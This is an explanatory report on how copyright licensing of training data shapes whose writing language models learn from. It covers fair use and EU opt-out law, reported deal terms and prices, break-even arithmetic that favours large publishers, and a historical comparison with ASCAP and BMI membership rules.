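# Licensing of AI training data and whose writing language models learn from

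## How text reaches a training corpus, and where licences enter

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to write from a very large body of text called its training corpus. People wrote most of that text, and copyright covers much of it. In recent years the companies that build these models have begun to pay for some of it through contracts with news groups, academic presses and other rightsholders. A rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright in a work, often the publisher rather than the writer. Societies that represent many rightsholders now offer licences too.

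Public argument about these licences is mostly about money, but a licence may also help determine whose writing a model learns from. It is easier for a developer to license text from a publisher with a legal department and a well-organised digital archive than from a village newspaper or a poet who writes in a small language. Whether that difference affects the model depends on whether the developer needed a licence at all, and on what happens to the text between the signing of the licence and the completion of the corpus.

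### From web page to corpus

Most training text comes from the web. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. Common Crawl, a public archive of these copies, holds more than 300 billion pages, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper for state legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers download the copies, filter them, remove the attribution and split the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model handles as numbers.

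Developers get books in other ways. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, downloaded millions of pirated copies from shadow libraries, websites that distribute books without permission. It also bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. A crawler that respects paywalls can't collect newspaper back issues, subscription journals or anything else behind one, so a developer that wants them usually has to buy access from the owner. A licence for such an archive provides the files as well as permission to use them.

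Much of the text a crawler collects never enters the corpus. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, describes how OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl down to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI's engineers removed near-duplicates and trained a small program to score each page by its likeness to text they trusted: Wikipedia, books, and web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted. Because such a filter measures resemblance to a chosen sample, a well-written page can score badly if it uses a dialect or covers a subject that the sample lacks. OpenAI withheld the details of its filtering for GPT-4.

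After filtering, the developer sets each source's sampling weight, which is how often training draws on the source relative to its size. OpenAI's filtered crawl held about 410 billion tokens and Wikipedia about 3 billion, but GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average and through less than half of the crawl. Wikipedia's weight was therefore nearly eight times the crawl's. A licensed archive could get a high or low weight, whatever its price.

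During training, the model repeatedly receives a run of tokens and predicts the next one. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, to make the next prediction slightly better. (These weights are unrelated to sampling weights.) According to leaked figures repeated by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, GPT-4 trained on some 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 10 trillion words. A newspaper archive of one billion words would make up a ten-thousandth of a corpus that size, unless the developer gave it extra sampling weight.

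### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also use text that it never trained on. In retrieval, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model composes an answer from them. Google's Gemini does this when someone asks about the news. It collects information from the web in real time, often press articles, to make its answers more accurate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

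Retrieval affects one answer, and the system can link to the page it drew on. If the publisher blocks access to the page, later answers will no longer draw on it. Training instead changes the model's weights, and the influence of any one text spreads across billions of them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee sees no practical way to remove a particular work from a trained model. Models sometimes memorise distinctive or often-repeated passages and reproduce them word for word, but they mostly retain patterns such as vocabulary, grammar and facts that many sources repeat.

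A publisher that withdraws from training affects only future models. A contract may cover training, retrieval or both, and newspaper reports of an "AI deal" do not always make clear which. A contract for retrieval alone does not change the training corpus.

### What developers may take without a licence

How much licences shape a training corpus depends on the law. If developers may legally train on anything they can read, licences affect little beyond access to closed archives. But if they need permission, nearly all the sources in the corpus will be those whose rights holders have signed licences. At the end of 2026, the United States, the European Union and Britain each fall somewhere different between these two positions, and none has settled the question.

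**United States.** American developers rely on fair use, a defence that excuses some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors together: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. Two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) gives both holdings in its headline. Alsup also approved Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm. He thought a model that could flood the market with competing works could well fail the fourth factor. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings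 to Case Records* stresses that each decision depends on the record in its own case.

If lost licence fees count as market harm under that fourth factor, every licensing deal a publisher signs strengthens the case that unlicensed training is not fair use. Both California judges rejected this argument as circular or nearly so, because losing a fee counts as harm only if the owner was already entitled to charge it.

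In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in September that ROSS, a start-up, had no fair use defence for training its legal search engine on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. ROSS's contractors had written about 25,000 practice memos, each with a legal question and a handful of passages from court opinions. They had taken many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. The lower court found that 2,243 headnotes had plainly been copied.

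The ruling's scope is debatable. ROSS was selling a direct substitute for Westlaw, while few chatbots are a direct substitute for any single book. But ROSS lost even though its engine generated no text and returned only passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain.

Authors, The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in the largest case, which is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI cites the US government's brief, among others, in its favour. It puts the number of works at stake at 10.8 million. In California,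 Judge Eumi Lee is hearing music publishers' claims that Anthropic trained on their lyrics. She called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to allow copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining. The directive defines mining broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information". Companies may use this exception without paying rightsholders, but rightsholders can opt out by reserving their works. For material on the open web, they must do so by machine-readable means.

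The opt-out works poorly in practice and has no standard format. Many sites use robots.txt, a small file of instructions to crawlers, but compliance is voluntary. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* notes that studies suggest many crawlers ignore it. A site that blocks crawlers too broadly may also disappear from search results. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary disagree about what counts as a valid opt-out. The European Commission closed a consultation on the matter in January 2026. CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026) describes the Commission's plan for an agreed list of opt-out protocols, updated at least every two years, which developers would have to respect under the EU's AI Act.

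Lawyers have also disputed whether a 2019 rule covers training a language model. On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, advised that it generally does, in a case that the Hungarian web publisher Like Company brought against Google over Gemini. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers still may not harvest plainly illegal sources, such as piracy sites and shadow libraries. Szpunar's position on this point is close to Alsup's.

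Szpunar's (2026) opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. He considers the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing shows that Gemini trained on Like Company's articles, and warns that some of his views on such questions are provisional. His view of retrieval is less favourable to Google. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, an answer can infringe a press publisher's right if the chatbot bypassed a paywall to reach the article, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. If the Court follows him, European publishers will have more to license for retrieval than for training.

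British law, as written, is stricter. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) lists a text-mining exception for non-commercial research only. According to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026), the government proposed a wider exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4, but abandoned it after musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against it. In August 2026, ministers replied to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* by promising to look at best practice on disclosing training data, as part of a review of creators' control over their work.

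The courts have not filled the gap. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the image-model developer Stability AI, lost in the High Court in 2025 and took the case to the Court of Appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* discusses the appeal. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. Developers can therefore avoid the strict rule by training elsewhere.

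### The ladder of licences

Where developers do pay, the arrangements range from private contracts to state-imposed charges. Several of these arrangements need a collecting society, an organisation that licenses the works of many rightsholders together and shares out the fees (European law calls it a collective management organisation). The works it is entitled to license are its repertoire. A blanket licence covers the whole repertoire for one fee, so a radio station with such a licence from a music society may play any song in the society's repertoire.

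1. A *bilateral licence* is a contract between one rightsholder and one developer. Wolters Kluwer cites a British Film Institute count of more than 79 such agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025.
2. A *voluntary collective licence* comes from a collecting society and covers only the rightsholders who have joined.
3. An *extended collective licence* starts from the same society and the same negotiation, but the law stretches the result to non-members of the same kind unless they opt out.
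4. A *statutory licence* is permission given by the law itself in return for payment. The rightsholder gets money and cannot refuse.
5. A *levy* is a charge on a product or on its revenue, which the law directs into a fund for rightsholders. It does not depend on any proof that the product used a particular work.

Lawyers object to the third and fourth arrangements mainly because they bind people who never agreed. The difference that matters most for the make-up of a corpus is how each arrangement treats a publisher that does nothing. Under the first two, its text stays unlicensed. Under an extended or statutory licence, the developer may use the text and the publisher is owed a payment. Article 4 also lets the developer use a silent publisher's text, but for free. A levy moves money but may leave the corpus unchanged, because a levy alone doesn't affect which sources the developer may use.

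Small publishers and individual writers often do nothing, because they lack the time to join a licensing scheme or have never heard of it. How their work is treated by default may therefore matter more to them than any clause in a contract.

### Representative of what?

People who worry about licensing often say that it will make the corpus less representative. A corpus is representative of a population when each group's share of the text is close to its share of that population. There are several populations to choose from, so the claim is clear only if they say which one they mean.

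In a hypothetical country with two languages, the smaller one is the mother tongue of 40% of the people. It accounts for 10% of the words the country's publishers produce and 25% of the questions people there type into chatbots. A developer's corpus for this country has 15% of its words in the smaller language.

| Target population | Smaller language's share of target | Its share of the corpus | Verdict |
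|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 40% | 15% | Far too little |
| Published words | 10% | 15% | Somewhat too much |
| Chatbot users' questions | 25% | 15% | Too little |

The corpus is the same in every row. The right row depends on what the model is for, so we can't find it by measurement. Someone who wants a record of a literature will count published works, and must then choose between counting words and counting titles, which favour different writers. Someone who wants a public service will count speakers. Counting users can shrink the target to fit the corpus, because people who get poor answers in their language may stop asking in it.

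Licensing everything would not meet the speakers' target in this example. If the corpus held one copy of everything the country's publishers have put out, 10% of it would be in the smaller language. To reach 40% without more writing in that language, the developer would have to use all of the smaller language's text and only a sixth of the larger one's, or use all of both and train on the smaller language's text six times as often.

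### The arithmetic of corpus share

Four quantities decide how much of a corpus comes from a given group of writers or publishers: how much text the group has published (T), what share of it the developer may use, which is the group's coverage (c), what share of that passes the quality filter (q), and the sampling weight (w). The group's corpus share is proportional to their product:

$$\text{share}_g = \frac{T_g \times c_g \times q_g \times w_g}{\sum_h T_h \times c_h \times q_h \times w_h}$$

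The denominator sums over all the groups, so the shares add up to 100%. Each share is a fraction of the text the model processes in training, so a text processed twice counts twice.

Licences affect a training corpus by determining how much of each publisher's text developers can use. In an invented example, large publishers hold 30 billion words and small publishers hold 70 billion. Developers use only licensed text, and they have licences for 80% of the large publishers' words and 10% of the small publishers'. That leaves 24 billion words from large publishers and 7 billion from small ones. If both groups' text is filtered and weighted equally, the small publishers' share falls from 70% of the existing text to about 23% of the text the model learns from (7 of 31 billion words).

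If developers halved both coverage figures, to 40% and 5%, the corpus would shrink by half but each group's share would stay the same, because shares depend only on the ratios between the groups. A gap in coverage compounds with a gap at the filtering step. If the filter passes 90% of the large publishers' licensed words and 60% of the small publishers', 21.6 billion and 4.2 billion words remain, and the small publishers' share falls to about 16%. Such a gap could arise if the filter's designers modelled it on the prose of big newspapers.

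The example assumes that unlicensed text stays out of the corpus. Under a broad reading of fair use, coverage would instead depend on what a developer can lawfully obtain, and the difference between 80% and 10% could disappear. An opt-out rule might even reverse it. Suppose the large publishers, which have staff to manage rights, reserve 60% of their text and the small ones reserve 10%. Coverage is then 40% for the large publishers and 90% for the small ones, which leaves 12 billion and 63 billion usable words, and the small publishers' share of the total rises to 84%. The large publishers can still sell licences to the text they reserved, which is much of the reason they reserve it.

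A developer could also correct the imbalance in the first example by adjusting the sampling weight, w. Coverage there is eight times as high for the large publishers, so giving the small publishers eight times the weight would restore their share to exactly 70%. But the model would then train on the same 7 billion words eight times for every pass through the large publishers' text. The other 63 billion words would still be missing, along with any information found only in them.

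## How deals between single publishers and developers select text

In the invented example above, developers had licences for 80% of the large publishers' words and 10% of the small publishers'. A gap like that would start with bilateral licences, because developers negotiate each one separately and choose which publishers to negotiate with.

### From first contact to signature

Publishers often approach developers about deals. Digiday, a trade publication, graded technology companies on their dealings with publishers and marked OpenAI down for leaving many approaches from both large and small publishers unanswered. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society described a similar experience to a House of Lords inquiry (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). She said her society had contacted almost every company with an image generator. Many preferred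 to wait for the government's decision on copyright, and none would pay for the society's bank of about 200,000 images, reasoning that they could probably get such pictures free elsewhere.

A publisher that gets no reply can block the developer's crawler or go to court. Indian news publishers were blocking OpenAI in June 2026, and exchange4media described the blocks as a negotiating tool. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025. The suit ended in May 2026 with a deal, which Everything-PR's *AI licensing tracker* counts as the first reported settlement of its kind. Folha and the web portal UOL will supply OpenAI with journalism for training, writes Christofoletti (2026), in *Acordo de UOL e Folha com OpenAI é boa notícia pra quem?*

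Press Gazette, which keeps a running list of news deals, describes three main things a publisher can agree to provide. One is an archive, such as the 101 years of journalism that Time opened to OpenAI. Another is a live feed, such as the current news that the Associated Press (AP) sends to Google for Gemini. The third is the right to display the publisher's work in answers. The Washington Post, for example, lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotations and links. Many contracts combine these, and publishers often get the developer's software as part of the deal.

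Whether a publisher's text enters a training corpus depends more on the uses its deal permits than on the articles it supplies. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023) clearly describes a deal that lets ChatGPT summarise the German group's articles, including paid ones, and lets OpenAI train on them. Le Monde let OpenAI train on its text in 2024 but excluded training from its 2025 contract with the search company Perplexity. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of its deal with the Guardian covers summaries, attribution and links. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) is harder to interpret, because it describes permission to display current and archived articles and to use them "to enhance its products", which could easily include training.

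Recent contracts lean towards retrieval. Digiday noticed the shift in 2025, and Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals, describes training as becoming less common in them in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In December, AP (2026) announced an agreement that brings its news to users of Apple's Siri AI. More deals therefore don't necessarily mean more licensed text in the training corpus.

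Most deals of known length run for two to five years. AP's first contract with OpenAI lasted two years, Axios signed for three and News Corp for five. When a contract expires, the developer can lose the feed and the display rights, but not what its models have already learned.

Publishers and developers keep most prices secret. Most of the prices in the table come from Press Gazette. The figure for Dotdash Meredith, the publisher of People and Investopedia, comes from its parent company's accounts. Willison (2025) calculates that this figure equals about 1% of the publisher's revenue. Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI employee who now runs the campaign group Fairly Trained, gave the House of Lords committee the HarperCollins price.

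| Seller and buyer | Year | Reported price | Announced or reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit – Google | 2024 | About $60m a year | Training |
| News Corp – OpenAI | 2024 | Over $250m across five years | Display and product improvement |
| News Corp – Meta | 2026 | Up to $50m a year for at least three years | Archive and new articles in Meta's AI tools |
| New York Times – Amazon | 2025 | $20m–$25m a year | Training and display |
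| Dotdash Meredith – OpenAI | 2024 | About $16m a year | Training and retrieval |
| Informa – Microsoft | 2024 | Over $10m, then three annual payments | Access to academic content to improve AI systems |
| HarperCollins – undisclosed buyer | 2024 | $5,000 a book | Training |
| Reach – Amazon | 2026 | Depends on usage | Amazon's Nova model and Alexa's answers |

These deals pay the most. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. The journalism institute Poynter (2024) expected AI companies to pay small outlets and outlets in poorer countries about $20,000 a year.

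### What 73 public deals have in common

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) compiles 73 publicly known data deals. News accounts for 26, images for 16, academic work for 15, and text or other material from platform users for 14. OpenAI is the buyer in 24, Google in six and Perplexity in three, and the buyer is unknown in eight.

No price is public for 57 of the deals. The disclosed amounts total $677.3 million. Only six deals give the creators of the material a share of the revenue, and a figure is available for only one of those, the HarperCollins deal, at $2,500 a book.

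According to the entries in Jia and colleagues' table, the $677.3 million includes all five years of News Corp's contract with OpenAI but only one year of Google's payments to Reddit. It also includes $178.8 million for images and health data. News Corp accounts for half of the remaining $498.5 million, which covers news, academic work and users' posts. Because 57 prices are missing, the total doesn't show how large the market is or whether News Corp's share of it is typical.

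Of the 73 entries on the list, four are court disputes rather than licences, including The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, and several others are unconfirmed. The list is better evidence of who sells and buys text than of how much text developers have licensed.

Later counts are higher than 73. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the number of licensing deals between rightsholders and AI companies at about 280 in April 2026, but Kelly counted 99 five months later. People who track deals evidently differ in what they count, so the difference between 73 and 280 can't be taken as growth.

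### When a contract is worth the trouble

A bilateral licence has costs that hardly depend on how much text it covers. Lawyers have to draft it, someone has to check which works the publisher really owns, and engineers have to move the files. Call this fixed cost F. If the text earns v dollars a word for the two sides together, a publisher with T words is worth a contract only when

$$T \times v > F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad T > \frac{F}{v}$$

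Suppose a deal costs $50,000 to negotiate and text earns $0.001 a word. The break-even point is then 50 million words.

If a deal needs 50 million words to cover the cost of the contract, a newspaper group that publishes 500 articles a day, at 600 words each, reaches that amount in under six months. A village weekly with 40 articles of 500 words an issue would need about 48 years. A novelist with ten books of 100,000 words each has a fiftieth of the required amount. A developer may therefore have no financial reason to license text from the weekly or the novelist, even if it is just as good, word for word.

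Both inputs are assumptions, and books can probably earn far more, judging by the HarperCollins price. At $5,000, a book of 100,000 words earns five cents a word, which lowers the break-even point to a million words, or ten books. Our novelist would just reach it. Someone with two books would not, though a large publisher can cover thousands of such authors with one contract. But at Poynter's figure for small outlets, $20,000 a year, a contract would take two and a half years to repay a $50,000 negotiation, which is longer than AP's first deal with OpenAI lasted.

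Cheaper contracts would make licensing worthwhile for smaller publishers. If F fell to $500, half a million words would be enough to justify a contract. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes online marketplaces that appeal for this reason, where publishers post terms and developers pay per use. Brookings warns that most of the start-ups running them depend on venture capital, and that the large technology companies could buy them. Pay-per-use fits retrieval better than training, because a developer can count how often an answer draws on an article but has no comparable count for a trained model.

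### One large publisher per country

Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Google signs a handful more, he said, while Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. This is one well-placed person's impression, but readers can compare it with Press Gazette's list.

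In continental Europe, OpenAI has generally signed one publisher per country. It has deals with Axel Springer in Germany, Le Monde in France and Prisa Media in Spain, while its deal with Schibsted covers both Norway and Sweden. It has no deal in Denmark because publishers there bargain as a group and their talks with OpenAI failed. OpenAI has signed more publishers per country in the English-speaking world, with at least ten American news and magazine companies, including AP and Axios, and three British ones.

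The break-even rule alone can't explain this pattern, because it leaves out overlap between publishers. France and Germany surely each have more than one publisher with 50 million words, and under the rule all of them should have contracts. But two national newspapers report many of the same events, so the second adds less than the first did. Suppose a second publisher has 100 million words, which would earn $100,000 on their own. If 60% of that value duplicates what the first publisher already supplies, the second adds $40,000, which is less than the $50,000 cost of negotiating. The second publisher would need 125 million words to break even.

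English has more users, so each word can bring in more revenue. If an English word brought in four times as much, the same second publisher would need only about 31 million words to get a contract. When overlap is included, the rule can therefore produce one contract in a smaller market and a dozen in English.

Negotiation costs leave out the threat of a lawsuit. Newton-Rex told the Lords committee that some companies buy licences because they expect to be sued. Such a developer might pay for text that adds almost nothing, provided the publisher can afford lawyers. Folha's deal could be an example. Negotiation costs and fear of litigation both favour large publishers, so we can't tell from the pattern of deals how much each contributes.

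### Whose writing is under contract

Of the 26 news entries that Jia and colleagues list, five involve publishers based outside the English-speaking countries, all of them European: Axel Springer, Le Monde, Prisa, Schibsted and Agence France-Presse. The list stops in 2025. Later deals have added languages, but often without training rights.

| Language | Publisher and buyer | Is training among the announced uses? |
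|---|---|---|
| English | New York Times – Amazon; Dotdash Meredith – OpenAI | Yes |
| German | Axel Springer – OpenAI | Yes |
| French | Le Monde – OpenAI | Yes |
| Spanish | Prisa Media – OpenAI | Yes |
| Portuguese | Folha and UOL – OpenAI | Yes |
| Norwegian, Swedish | Schibsted – OpenAI | No: current articles for summaries |
| Japanese | NewsPicks and Minkabu Infonoid – Perplexity | No: a share of advertising revenue from answers |
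| Indonesian, Korean | Kompas, Antara and Yonhap – Google | No: news features and real-time information |

The five languages with training deals all come from Europe and have very large numbers of speakers. In January 2025, Indian publishers complained in court papers that OpenAI had partners elsewhere but none in India. The Times of India later joined a Google pilot, which Press Gazette classes as a commercial partnership rather than a licence.

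Within a country, a small newspaper's chances of being licensed depend heavily on its owner. Gannett's contract with Perplexity covers USA Today and more than 200 local titles, and Hearst's with OpenAI covers 40 newspapers. The owner negotiates once and spreads the cost over the whole chain, while an independent paper of the same size, with the same kind of reporting, has to pay the full cost of its own negotiation.

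Independent publishers more often get grants. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes OpenAI's support for the American Journalism Project, a funder of nonprofit newsrooms. The first round, in 2023, brought $5 million in cash and $5 million in technology credits, and the project gave direct grants to 31 newsrooms. The money helps newsrooms build AI tools but doesn't license their articles, so it doesn't increase their coverage in licensed data. Apple may be starting to do more for local titles. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reports that Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, some of them local, on undisclosed financial terms. The partnerships bring the publishers' journalism to users of Siri AI.

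Academic authors' writing enters these deals through their publishers. According to press reports cited by Jia and colleagues, Taylor & Francis, which Informa owns, made its deal with Microsoft without its authors' knowledge, while Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000 authors and asked them to opt in. Self-published novelists, poets and independent bloggers have no publisher to sign for them, and most have written too little to attract a contract of their own.

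### Platforms that sell what their users write

Writing by bloggers and hobbyists reaches licensed corpora through platforms such as Reddit, Stack Overflow, Tumblr and WordPress.com, which hold text from enormous numbers of people. Users give the platform broad rights to reuse their text when they open an account and accept the terms of service. The platform gets these rights at almost no cost and can then sell the whole collection in one contract.

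According to Jia and colleagues, Reddit had sold data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and had passed none of the money to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Google alone pays Reddit about $60 million a year, more than OpenAI pays News Corp.

These sales partly offset the corpus's bias towards large publishers. A retired plumber's advice about boilers is in Reddit's archive on the same terms as anyone else's. But a platform's archive represents only the people who post there, in proportion to how much they post. Reddit users' upvotes also helped to choose text from other websites, through GPT-3's quality filter.

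Press Gazette points out that people paste news articles into Reddit posts, so Google's contract with Reddit may also cover journalism that the newspapers never licensed.

### If developers take the text anyway

How these deals select text might matter little for training if developers use unlicensed text anyway, and there is good evidence that they have. Karen Rønde, who heads the Danish publishers' collecting society, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on Danish articles but won't pay for them. Folha's *Funcionários da Microsoft e da OpenAI temem que IA cometa 'maior roubo* (2026), a translated New York Times report, describes court documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI employees worried about the use of millions of news articles to build AI systems. Newton-Rex told the Lords committee that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on 7,087 books from the self-publishing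 site Smashwords.

Suppose a publisher has a billion words, and 900 million of them are on open web pages that crawlers copied years ago. A licence for the whole archive adds 100 million words, which is 11% more text from this publisher but only 0.001% of a corpus of ten trillion words. The publisher gets paid and the developer gets legal safety and a supply of new articles, but the model trains on nearly the same text as before.

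This argument applies to text that was open to crawlers, in countries where courts allow the copying or nobody enforces a ban, but it applies much less well to closed archives. If only 100 million of the publisher's billion words were on open pages, the same licence would multiply the usable text by ten. Time's older issues, subscription journals and books in copyright are more like closed archives, unless the developer uses pirated copies. Some publishers also allege that crawlers got past their paywalls, which would make their archives less closed than they appear.

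Blocking can also lead a developer that relies on fair use to pay for text. Anthropic long refused to pay news publishers, arguing that fair use covered what its crawler collected. Some publishers then blocked the crawler, and Claude answered questions about current events poorly. In November 2026 Anthropic signed its first news licence, with AP, for live results on the night of the American midterm elections. 凤凰网's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese account of Adweek's reporting, describes both the blocks and the licence terms.

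AP's contract is for retrieval, so it is evidence that a developer may have to pay for fresh news, but not that training corpora lack AP's older articles. The blocks could still affect training over time, because a crawler that obeys them will miss articles that later models would have learned from. In a 2025 lawsuit, Reddit alleged that Anthropic's crawlers did not always obey, and that they visited its site more than 100,000 times after being asked to stay away.

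A licence could also change how much a model learns from text the developer already has. Clean files from a publisher are easier to use than scraped pages, and a developer might give them a higher sampling weight. OpenAI's announcement of the Axel Springer deal mentions training on the group's "quality content" but gives neither a word count nor a sampling weight, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did this.

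### Developers who cannot pay

A small developer needs more text from each deal to break even. The negotiation still costs $50,000, but the text earns less because fewer people use the model. If a developer has a hundredth of a large rival's users and earns a hundredth as much per word, its break-even point rises from 50 million words to 5 billion. Few publishers are that big, and those that are can charge News Corp's prices. Negotiating 280 contracts at $50,000 each would cost $14 million, not including payments to the publishers.

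Newton-Rex told the Lords committee that some start-ups had lost funding because they licensed their training data. Investors asked how they could compete with rivals that took the same material for free. He attributes the lack of licensing to unwillingness, because he considers licensing a solved problem. His own experience partly supports him. At Stability AI he helped to license 800,000 songs in a single deal, in return for a share of revenue, but the seller was an audio company that already held the whole catalogue. Without such a seller, a developer would have to find and sign the owners one by one. At $50,000 each, negotiating with a million website owners would cost $50 billion. This cost is the main practical argument that nobody can license everything.

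Sharing revenue removes the upfront payment. ProRata, a start-up whose search tool answers only from licensed material, gives publishers half of the revenue that their content brings in. It has signed more than 200 partners, which have almost 1,500 publications. This approach suits a search tool because it can trace an answer to its sources. A small developer training a general model has no equally simple way to work out whom to pay. If courts decide that training needs permission, such a developer may have to rely on out-of-copyright books, openly licensed pages and whatever publishers will give it for free, while larger rivals can also license newspaper text.

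## How membership rules at ASCAP and BMI shaped the music on American radio

A collecting society can negotiate for publishers too small to get their own contracts, but someone has to decide which rightsholders it will represent. ASCAP, which had strict admission rules, licensed most of the popular music on American radio until 1940, when broadcasters set up BMI as a rival that accepted almost anyone. The historical record only partly supports the claim by BMI's admirers that it opened the airwaves to country music and rhythm and blues.

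### ASCAP and the blanket licence

The Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers control over public performances of their music for profit. No songwriter could enforce this right alone, because hundreds of restaurants might be playing the same song on the same night. In 1914 a group of songwriters and publishers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) to enforce it together. Members pooled their copyrights, and ASCAP sold each venue a blanket licence to the whole pool. The copyright lawyer Gary Rosen explains in *Performing for profit* that the founders borrowed this method from Europe.

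Many venues refused to pay. Shanley's, a New York restaurant, fought the composer Victor Herbert up to the Supreme Court over whether it played music "for profit" if diners paid only for dinner. In 1917 the Court ruled for Herbert. *ASCAP is founded* recounts Oliver Wendell Holmes's reasoning that the restaurant used music to make money, and that it didn't matter whether the music paid for itself. Courts later extended the ruling to cinemas and radio stations.

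Once a radio station has bought a blanket licence from ASCAP for, say, $10,000 a year, playing another ASCAP song costs it nothing. To play an outsider's song, the station has to find the owner and pay whatever the owner asks. If that is $5, the station has a reason to play the song only if it will bring in at least $5 more than an ASCAP song would. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) made this argument in its 1940 pamphlet *Portrait of a "Protector"*. It said that stations that had already paid for ASCAP's music could not afford to pay twice, and that ASCAP songs were therefore almost the only popular songs on the air.

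NAB was fighting ASCAP over fees and had every reason to portray it as a monopolist, but the economic argument is sound. Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens later made a similar one in his dissent in a 1979 case about blanket licences, which the Television Music License Committee (2019), the bargaining body for local television stations, quotes. Stevens pointed out that a new songwriter can't break into such a market by offering a song unusually cheaply, because a station with a blanket licence pays nothing extra to play another song it covers.

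### Who could join

The blanket licence made ASCAP membership valuable, and ASCAP granted it sparingly. An applicant needed five published songs, usually hits, according to *The Explosion of American Music, 1940-1990* (Kingsbury, Rumble and Pugh, 1990), a history that BMI commissioned for its fiftieth anniversary. Stations preferred the music they were already paying for, so songwriters outside ASCAP struggled to get the hits they needed to join. ASCAP's directors made the final decision on applications, and NAB complained that they elected each other.

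By 1939 ASCAP had about 1,100 writers and 140 publishers, and the publishers were based in only nine states. About fifteen publishers controlled 90% of the most-played songs on radio networks such as NBC and CBS, which supplied the same programmes to stations across the country. According to Rosen, ASCAP's criteria shut out "race" music (the industry's name for Black popular music), "hillbilly" or country music, Latin music and gospel.

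Gene Autry, the singing cowboy, later testified that he applied to ASCAP in 1930 and could not get a hearing. He had songs in the Sears, Roebuck catalogue that counted as big hits at the time. ASCAP admitted him eight years later, when he was one of the biggest box-office attractions in films, but only as a non-participating member, a probationary class that received no royalties. Autry thought his film career had done more to get him in than his songs.

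ASCAP did admit some Black composers. Garofalo, in *Media, Technology, and the African American Music Business*, counts six among its 170 charter members: Harry Burleigh, Will Marion Cook, Cecil Mack, Will Tyers and the brothers James Weldon and J. Rosamond Johnson. W. C. Handy joined later, and the Library of Congress's *ASCAP* lists his "Beale Street Blues" among members' compositions. These men wrote for the stage, the concert hall or the sheet-music trade. A blues singer who recorded for a flat fee and never published a score had little chance of meeting a rule that counted published songs, even if the directors had been unprejudiced. Garofalo's count doesn't show how much of the exclusion came from the rule and how much from the directors.

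Most composers for New York's Yiddish theatre were also outside ASCAP. In 1932 some of them, including Sholom Secunda and Joseph Rumshinsky, founded the Society of Jewish Composers, Publishers and Songwriters on ASCAP's model. It signed up Yiddish radio stations, hotels and wedding halls, and was profitable within a year. Secunda's "Bei Mir Bistu Shein" made him its most lucrative member. ASCAP later tried to recruit him, but he stayed because he feared the society would collapse without him. It lasted until 1954, when its remaining members joined ASCAP.

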